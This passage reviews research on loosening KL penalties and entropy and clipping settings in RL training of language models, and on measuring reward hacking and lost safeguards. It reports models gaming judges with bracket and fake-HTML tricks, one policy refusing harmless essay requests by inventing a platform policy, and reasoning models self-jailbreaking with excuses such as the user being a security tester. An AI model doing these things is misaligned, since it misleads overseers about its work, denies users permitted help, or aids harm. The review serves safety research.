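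Selective loosening relies on a correct checker. If the checker is flawed, a newly discovered exploit on a hard question looks just like a rare correct answer and gets the same large discount.

Training sometimes fails without a KL penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, taught models to answer questions about the sizes, positions and numbers of objects in videos. Training easily collapsed when the penalty's coefficient, β, was zero, but a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that the cause may be specific to the task. Their models also learned to satisfy the required answer format without doing the observation it was meant to encourage, so a penalty strong enough to stabilize training did not prevent reward hacking. Larger models can collapse too. In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), reward crashed during large-scale training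 without the KL penalty.

The ablations with exact scores are as follows.

| Study and training method | Test | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, correctness reward | Five mathematics tests | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Han and colleagues, self-aligned reward | Five mathematics tests | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B model | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA | 45.2 | 47.1 |
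| Hong and colleagues, standard GRPO | MathVista | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Hong and colleagues, standard GRPO | MathVerse | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Each entry is a single score, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could drift by quite different amounts, so a difference of a point or two could disappear if someone repeated the experiment. It is fairly safe to conclude that removing the penalty often somewhat improves the skill being trained. There is much less evidence that removing it is harmless elsewhere, because most of these studies did not test for other effects.

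### Entropy collapse

Dropping the KL penalty can also affect the variety of a model's answers. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy early in training, after which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. *DAPO* reports it in its first runs. It slows learning because a model trained with GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be correct 44% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

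The upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens. *DAPO* raises the limit from 20% to 28% above a token's earlier probability, a change called Clip-Higher. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and rises by the full amount with each batch, it needs 22 batches to reach 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. After the change, entropy stayed higher and the AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38, a small gain. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, but luck in sampling alone could still move it by a point or more.

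He et al. tested the same change in their own system. Raising the limit to 25% or 26.5% slowed the collapse and improved scores. At 28%, the value used in *DAPO*, entropy rose sharply and scores did not improve. A setting that helps one system can thus destabilize another, even when both train on similar problems.

The entropy bonus was even harder to set. In one series of runs by He and colleagues, entropy still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.0001, but with 0.0005 or more it eventually rose sharply and ruined the model. In an earlier experiment with a different setup, 0.005 had worked better than 0.001. When they trained on two mathematics datasets with the same coefficient and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily on one and rose steadily on the other.

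He and colleagues chose a target for entropy instead of a coefficient. When entropy is below the target of 0.2, the system raises the coefficient by 0.005 per training step, and when entropy is above it, the system lowers the coefficient and switches the bonus off. This prevented collapse and improved scores, but entropy remained unstable when the system took four training steps per batch. They suspected that the bonus was raising the probability of many irrelevant tokens, since it covers the entire vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* later made much the same diagnosis. *Reward Budgeting* argues that entropy should fall during learning, which is also a reason to doubt any fixed target.

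He and colleagues got a better model by taking fewer steps on each batch of answers. With two or four steps, entropy collapsed quickly and scores stalled. With one step, entropy declined gradually and scores kept improving, without any entropy bonus or KL penalty. After 2,700 steps, the model trained this way scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the 70.2% of their final 7B model. The extra updates added almost no time, because the system spent most of its time generating answers.

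### Why "looser" is ambiguous for entropy

With the KL penalty, a smaller β always means a looser constraint, but entropy settings have no such clear direction. An entropy bonus restricts the model by stopping it from settling on the answers with the highest reward, but it also makes the model freer by keeping more answers available. Removing the bonus lifts that restriction and may leave a model that can do only one thing.

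Clipping has a similar problem, because loosening the upper limit and loosening the lower limit work against each other. Raising the upper limit tends to increase entropy. *DAPO* left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, which narrows the range of answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) found the same opposition. With the usual equal limits, the upper clip had the stronger effect, so entropy fell even when the rewards were random.

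The constraints also interact, since a KL penalty can act as an entropy bonus. When He and colleagues compared a β of 0.001 with 0, the entropy target was active in both runs. Their result therefore applies to removing the KL penalty while another mechanism keeps outputs varied. Without that mechanism, removing the penalty might have caused variety to collapse.

Entropy has no fixed relation to safety. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, raising its entropy by spreading out its probabilities makes it comply more often, and lowering its entropy makes it comply less. If the model complies 99% of the time, the effects are reversed. Training can also change entropy on mathematics problems without changing it on dangerous requests. Finding out which of these happens requires testing the model on dangerous requests at several entropy settings. He et al. scored their entropy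 experiments on AIME problems and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and neither contains requests that a model should refuse.

### New skill or more reliable old skill

Even within mathematics, a higher score can reflect a new skill or a more reliable old one. One test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

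pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%, so pass@k with a large k reveals skills that a single attempt usually misses. *DAPO* reports an average over 32 attempts, which is a more precise estimate of pass@1, not a measure of pass@32.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

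Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

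If training only reweighted the original model's answers, the trained model would solve no new problems, but it would not have to lose any. The filtered model keeps every correct answer the reference policy could give, so it can solve every problem the reference could. A fall in pass@k at large k is therefore a sign of lost variety, as in the collapse Dymetman described. A looser constraint could cause this loss while raising the usual benchmark score.

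One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues addressed this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found valid solutions for most of them. Programming tests are also much harder to pass by guessing. But guessing is a real concern for mathematics datasets. When He and colleagues inspected their dataset, they found questions that made no sense, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7". A model had still matched the recorded answer at least once in 16 attempts. They thought that either the model had trained on similar questions or the answers were easy to guess.

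In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA replied by training a model for much longer, running more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the model. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt, with particularly clear gains on logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

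The results are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly reweights existing skills, while long training on unfamiliar problems can build new ones. Pass@k cannot fully confirm this, because a starting model that fails all 128 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 2%, and longer training could be amplifying very rare successes. Still, a skill that appears once in many thousands of attempts has no practical use, so the distinction between learning a skill and making it reliable matters less as the starting rate approaches zero.

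*ProRL* also weakens the case that long reasoning requires dropping the KL penalty. Resetting the reference let the model move far from its starting point while a penalty still limited its drift from each new reference. Liu and colleagues argued that keeping a penalty makes more sense when training starts from a model that can already reason than when it starts from a base model. But the 1.5B model that Wang and colleagues used had already been trained with ProRL, and it improved further without a penalty. The two results may be consistent if a penalty is most useful during very long training, as the late decline reported by Hong and colleagues also suggests.

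Resets have a drawback for safety, though. Each one makes the drifted model the new starting point. If the model has become slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests, the penalty will then help preserve that change. Pass@k would not reveal this, because it measures capability, just as pass@1 does.

### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

Benchmark scores also depend on the program that checks the answers. He and colleagues compared several checkers for mathematics and found that two of them accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones than the one they chose. If the same checker supplies both the training reward and the test score, a model that learns to exploit its mistakes will appear to improve on both. Given Moya and colleagues' result, the training record alone would not reveal the exploitation.

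None of the tests in these ablations contains requests for malware or weapons, or measures whether a model asks permission before a risky action. Wang and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that rewards based on mathematical truth minimize the risk of harmful content during training. This is plausible for the training prompts, but it doesn't show how the finished model responds to other prompts.

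Testing whether removing a constraint makes a model comply with more harmful requests would take little compute. If compliance rose from 2% to 5%, a test with about 600 harmful requests per model would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single training step in the *DAPO* setup uses 8,192 generated answers, more than ten times as many as testing one model would require. The test would be most informative for models that have already learned to refuse, and the developer would need to run it both with and without the constraint.

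## Ablations checked against a more trusted reward

A researcher can check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement by scoring each training run with both the proxy reward it optimizes and a gold reward not used in training. If loosening a constraint raises both rewards, the model has probably improved, but if the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, training has exploited the proxy.

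### The gold-reward design

Human judgment would be the natural gold reward, but it is expensive to collect at many points in many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the gold reward. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these. They then used PPO to optimize a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

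Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern known as overoptimization. Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues cited a fall like this as evidence that the proxy's errors are not both light-tailed and independent of true value.

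The models in these experiments are now old and small, but researchers still use the design.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fit the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs:

gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a sets the initial gain, and b sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. (The paper calls these α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Scores are in standard deviations of the gold reward, and the starting policy scores 0. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope goes to infinity.

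The slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b. Setting this to zero gives ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward there is b × d. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. Past a KL divergence of 148, the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues found that a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If a larger proxy lowers b to 0.16, the gold reward peaks at 1.34, at a KL divergence of 70.

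| KL divergence from start | Gold reward, b = 0.20 | Gold reward, b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| 200 | −0.42 | 1.08 |

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, but in one set they varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. A larger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

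If the penalty works this way, lowering β raises the gold reward until it peaks and reduces it after that. Suppose a developer lowers β and the final KL divergence rises from 20 to 70. In the table, the gold reward falls from 0.90 to 0.63 with the weaker proxy and rises from 1.16 to 1.34 with the better one. The proxy reward would probably rise in both cases, so the developer could not use it to tell them apart.

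The penalty also widened the gap between the two scores. At the same KL divergence, penalized runs earned more proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the penalty made training more efficient.

Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also constrained their unpenalized runs by slowing the model's drift from its starting point.

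### Rewards that are harder to exploit

Since the peak depends on the proxy, a better proxy should allow a looser penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously, either taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty when the scores differed.

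With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty weight β of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward. With the cautious combinations, a β of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce the gold reward. Without any penalty, the cautious combinations still overoptimized, though less than a single proxy did.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, dropped the penalty altogether. They started with an ordinary reward model trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then repeatedly sampled 64 summaries of a post from a language model, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the reward model to lower its score relative to a summary from the reference policy. The reward model still had to predict the original preferences, so a summary could keep a high score only if the preference data supported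 it.

They next trained 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO on each reward, with and without the KL penalty. A separate model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL with penalty | Win rate without | KL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

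Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward. The pessimistic reward already gives low scores to summaries that the data do not support, so adding a KL penalty also keeps the policy from good summaries. A large KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking unless we know which reward the policy was trained on.

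But the best two results are almost equal, at 40.8% and 40.2%, so the pessimistic reward made the penalty unnecessary on this task without producing much better summaries. Xu and colleagues also tested continuations of movie reviews, with positive sentiment as the reward. There the pessimistic reward without a penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with one. The model that judged these results had also labeled the training data. Both tasks are narrow. The summary experiment also only compares having a penalty with having none, so an intermediate β might have done better with either reward.

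### Keeping training where the reward is accurate

Another approach changes how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to a response makes its score drop. If true quality changes more gradually, a sharp peak is probably an error in the proxy. The method penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward broader peaks. It estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, shifting the model's weights slightly along it, and computing the gradient again.

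The researchers compared this with a KL penalty on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the preference data and to judge the results. They tuned the strength of each method.

| Qwen2.5 policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

All of these runs used early stopping, but adding a KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. If the penalty had only the same effect as early stopping, it should have added little. The equivalence Gao and colleagues found between the two may therefore not hold for other models and algorithms.

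The paper's mathematics experiments give a cleaner test, because the trusted measure is the correctness of the final answer. The researchers trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using either an automatic check of the answer or a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table gives the accuracy on test problems.

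| Reward for correctness | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the automatic check, removing the KL penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's, much like the benchmark ablations under verifiable rewards. With a language model as judge, removing the penalty lowered the larger model's accuracy from 55.5% to 1.9%, far below its starting accuracy. The researchers saw policies fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's results come from single runs, and the researchers did not tune β for this task, but a drop of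 more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that if the proxy has a broad peak in the wrong place, such as a general preference for flattery, the gradient penalty could steer training toward it.

The same paper studied reference resets under a learned reward. On the Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. They raised it from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

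With ideal training, resets would have the same effect as lowering β. Under the reweighting formula, each round of training multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), up to a constant. After five rounds the factor is exp(5 × reward/β), the same as in a single run with one-fifth of the β.

In practice, no fixed β on the smaller Pythia model reached the gold reward that resets did. Keeping the original reference and lowering β in steps to match the resets helped, but it also fell short. The difference must come from the path that training took. After each reset, the gradient first grew and then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next round began where the proxy was more reliable. Resetting shifts the frontier, which changing β alone did not do. But it takes many more training steps, and on the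 general instructions it did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the 3B model, at 49.2% against 52.8%.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also shifted the frontier. GRPO reinforces any response whose reward is above its group's average, including bad responses that the proxy wrongly scores above it. For each response, their method calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move that response to the other side of the average. It gives less weight to responses that a small change would move across, and can reverse the update for the least certain ones.

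The test of the new method used Reddit summaries and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In the standard run with β at 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, and the final win rate was 21.0%. The new method reached 60.0% with the same β. Even at its peak, the standard run's gold reward was lower than the new method's at the end of training. With β at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so the new method still needed some KL penalty. Its advantage was also much smaller for some larger models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, where the win rates were 91.2% and 89.9%.

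Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by its gold win rate, and Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalties for their main PPO comparison by final performance on the gold reward. A developer without a gold reward could not tune this way, so the same methods may do somewhat worse in ordinary use.

### When the gold reward is wrong

In these experiments, a response is good by definition if the gold model gives it a high score. Gao and colleagues note that their design therefore cannot detect a mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

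Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which a policy fooled the gold reward. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as proxies to imitate its scores. Proxies that gave a score directly produced the usual pattern, in which proxy scores were near 9 while gold scores fell. Larger proxies delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

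Liu and colleagues then used proxies that reasoned in writing before scoring and had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning. This time both scores rose to high levels, which would normally indicate a real improvement. But when they read the responses of the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to refuse. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays, made up the text of that policy, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response a 9. The model used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to counter it did not work.

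The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Both the gold reward and an outside benchmark therefore showed a large capability gain in a model that was refusing harmless requests. Agreement between two scores is weak evidence when both come from language models that the same strategy can exploit, especially if one was trained on the other's judgments.

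Like the capability benchmarks, Reddit summaries, movie reviews and grade-school mathematics contain almost no dangerous requests for a model to refuse, so a gold reward measured on them can miss a loss of safety. Averaging over a broader set of prompts can still hide the loss. Suppose that 1% of the prompts are dangerous and that the gold model scores compliance 3 points below refusal on them. If a policy goes from always refusing these requests to always complying, its average gold reward falls by only 0.03, and an improvement of 0.1 on the other prompts outweighs this. Reporting the gold reward separately for dangerous prompts would reveal the loss, as long as the gold model does score refusals higher there.

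## Tests of harmful compliance before and after training

Researchers can test for lost safeguards directly by giving a model harmful requests before and after training and counting how often it complies. Cho and colleagues did this to check their theory, which predicts that training will not change safety if safety is independent of success.

### A paired comparison

Cho and colleagues compared eight trained Qwen2.5 models, each with the model it was trained from. Six had learned mathematics or programming from verifiable rewards. The team trained three of these and took the other three from public projects. The remaining two models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning.

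Each model answered up to 1,418 harmful prompts. A thousand came from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, and the rest from four smaller sets on hate speech, polarizing topics, physical safety and other harmful questions. One automatic judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another, the HarmBench classifier, labeled it harmful or not. Both models in a pair answered the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out.

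After training on verifiable rewards, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points on average, and the harmfulness score hardly changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the share rose by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues concluded that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning while maintaining safety, but the results for individual models are less reassuring.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts, before → after | MATH500 accuracy, before → after |
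|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 62.6% → 52.6% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (own model) | 62.6% → 38.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, programming | 14.3% → 14.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (own model) | 14.3% → 17.1% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
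| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (own model) | 9.9% → 15.7% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | 81.6% → 91.6% |

The average fell only because of the two pairs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already gave harmful answers to most of these prompts, so training could remove few refusals. In each of the other four pairs, the share of harmful answers over all five prompt sets rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points.

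The rise in the 32B model's harmful answers is hard to attribute to chance. It gave 157 harmful answers to the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 99 from its starting model. The assumption least favorable to a real increase is that no prompt drew a harmful answer from both models, so that 256 prompts changed from one kind of answer to the other. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a gap of 58 or more would occur about three times in 10,000. The other judge's score on these prompts also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. But the model changed little on the four smaller sets, and it comes from a single training run.

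### Why a test can miss a rise

Cho and colleagues tested whether harmfulness had risen, with no change as the null hypothesis. The p-values were 0.97 for the score and 1.00 for the share of harmful answers. These high values mean that the data do not support a rise, but they are not evidence that there was none, because a small test can easily miss a real one. Two of the sets had only 100 prompts each. If training raised a model's harmful compliance from 14% to 20%, a test of that size that treats the two models' answers as independent would detect the rise only about three times in ten.

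To show that there was no important rise, a researcher can decide beforehand how large a rise would matter, say two points, and check whether the whole confidence interval is below that. The 95% interval for the average over the six pairs is −4.1 to −2.3 points, which is entirely below two. The programming model's share of harmful answers on the BeaverTails prompts rose by 0.6 points, but the interval of roughly −2.5 to 3.7 extends above two, so the true rise could be as much as a quarter of the starting rate.

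The narrow interval for the average also depends on counting every prompt as a separate observation. That is reasonable for a question about these six models. But a developer about to train another model needs to know how much the result varies between models, and there are only six observations of that. Treating each pair as one observation widens the interval to about −13 to 7 points. Even this may be too narrow, because some pairs share a starting model.

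The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The two fine-tuned models gained 10 points or more on MATH500 and rose from 13% to at least 53% on AIME 2024. The 32B model trained on verifiable rewards gained less than a point on MATH500 and solved one more AIME problem out of 30. Such a small change was less likely to weaken its refusals. Only two models in the table made large MATH500 gains from verifiable rewards, and both started from versions without instruction tuning. The one that started from Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.6 points, while its share of harmful answers rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance. The instruction-tuned models, which gave fewer harmful answers to begin with, made no comparable measured gain from verifiable rewards.

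Finally, the experiment cannot show the effect of loosening the KL penalty, because Cho and colleagues used a small β throughout and never trained the same model at two values of β. The 7B and 32B models they compared differed in both β and size.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger losses. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. The reasoning training was benign, mostly mathematics, science and programming. Comparison models without this training gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time.

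In many cases, the model's written reasoning identified the request as harmful and then gave an excuse for helping. When the request was for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model's reasoning included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Other models' excuses were that the question was hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because it happens without the trick that a user plays on a model in an ordinary jailbreak. Using GPT-5 to detect such reasoning, they found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the remaining harmful answers must have another cause. On 250 examples that they labeled by hand, GPT-5 detected 93% of the cases, and 94% of those it flagged were correct.

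Five of the nine models had only supervised fine-tuning, one had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and one had no documented method. Yong and Bach list the other two as trained by reinforcement learning alone. But one of these, NVIDIA's *ProRL* model, started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning and was compared with the model before that fine-tuning. This leaves UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, trained on about 47,000 mathematics examples, as the only clear case of reinforcement learning weakening refusals.

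One case still shows that this kind of training does not always preserve safety. The two studies' results probably differ partly because their judges used different criteria. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it gave even one useful detail, whereas HarmBench does not count vague or very short answers as harmful. These criteria cannot fully explain the difference between the reasoning models and the models they were compared with, since the same judge scored both.

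The models could apparently still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the models labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This second result is limited evidence of recognition, because every prompt in the set is harmful and a model that labeled everything unsafe would score 100%. Measuring discriminability (d′) requires harmless prompts as well.

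Yong and Bach also examined the internals of s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. They instructed the model it was trained from either to comply with a set of questions or to refuse them, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The average difference in activations between the two conditions gave a direction associated with compliance. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, by instructing the model to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The closer new activations lie to one of these directions, the more strongly they represent compliance or perceived harm.

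On harmful requests, the starting model had a strongly negative compliance value at the end of the prompt, and s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one, so training had made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning. In 102 hand-labeled cases, a self-jailbreaking excuse in the reasoning raised the compliance value by a further 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both changes were close to zero. Adding the harmfulness direction back into the activations after the excuse restored many refusals.

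These measurements are good evidence that the excuses affect the model's later behavior, but they don't explain where the excuses come from. Phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", did not appear in the model's 1,000 training examples. The measurements also come mainly from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may weaken refusals in some other way.

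Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples and trained the model again. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science questions. On prompts written to get around safeguards, harmful answers fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. A Llama model improved about as much. The retrained model still produced self-jailbreaking reasoning in about 37% of its safe answers, but it refused anyway. The model therefore did not have to lose its refusals in order to reason better.

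### When a harm score tracks capability

Measures of safety can depend on capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability scores and found that many of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A developer could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

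A model's answers can be scored as more harmful after training even if it refuses exactly as often as before, because the StrongREJECT judge scores the content of an answer and ignores how willing the model sounds. Suppose a model tries to help with 40% of harmful requests and half of its attempts contain something useful, so that 20% of its answers count as harmful. If training improves its knowledge and three-quarters of its attempts become useful, the figure rises to 30% with no change in the refusal rate. The model has become more dangerous, but restoring a KL penalty to protect refusals would address the wrong cause.

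Something like the reverse may have happened to the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Cho and colleagues trained. Its share of harmful answers on the BeaverTails prompts fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the other judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. On the hate-speech prompts, the share of harmful answers fell while the score rose. If the model had started refusing again, both measures should have fallen. A model that still complied but answered more vaguely could produce this pattern, since HarmBench does not count vague answers as harmful. Recording refusals separately from the usefulness of the answers would distinguish the two explanations.

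### Experiments that vary the penalty

Very few published experiments seem to both vary a constraint and measure safety. The clearest is in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may recommend self-harm when a user asks an everyday question.

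Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. They added a KL penalty toward the original model and tried five values of its coefficient. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to the training and questions from the same field as the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were misaligned. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

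| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The right-hand column measures how well the model learned the behavior it was trained on, which in this case was bad. Loosening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 considerably improved this learning and increased broad misbehavior sixfold. Loosening it from 0.03 to zero added almost no learning but raised misbehavior from 10.7% to 18.8%. In that range, a looser penalty brings only harm, and a developer who measured only the trained skill would not notice. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a short period of training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread, which suggests that a penalty relaxed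 late in training may offer little lasting protection.

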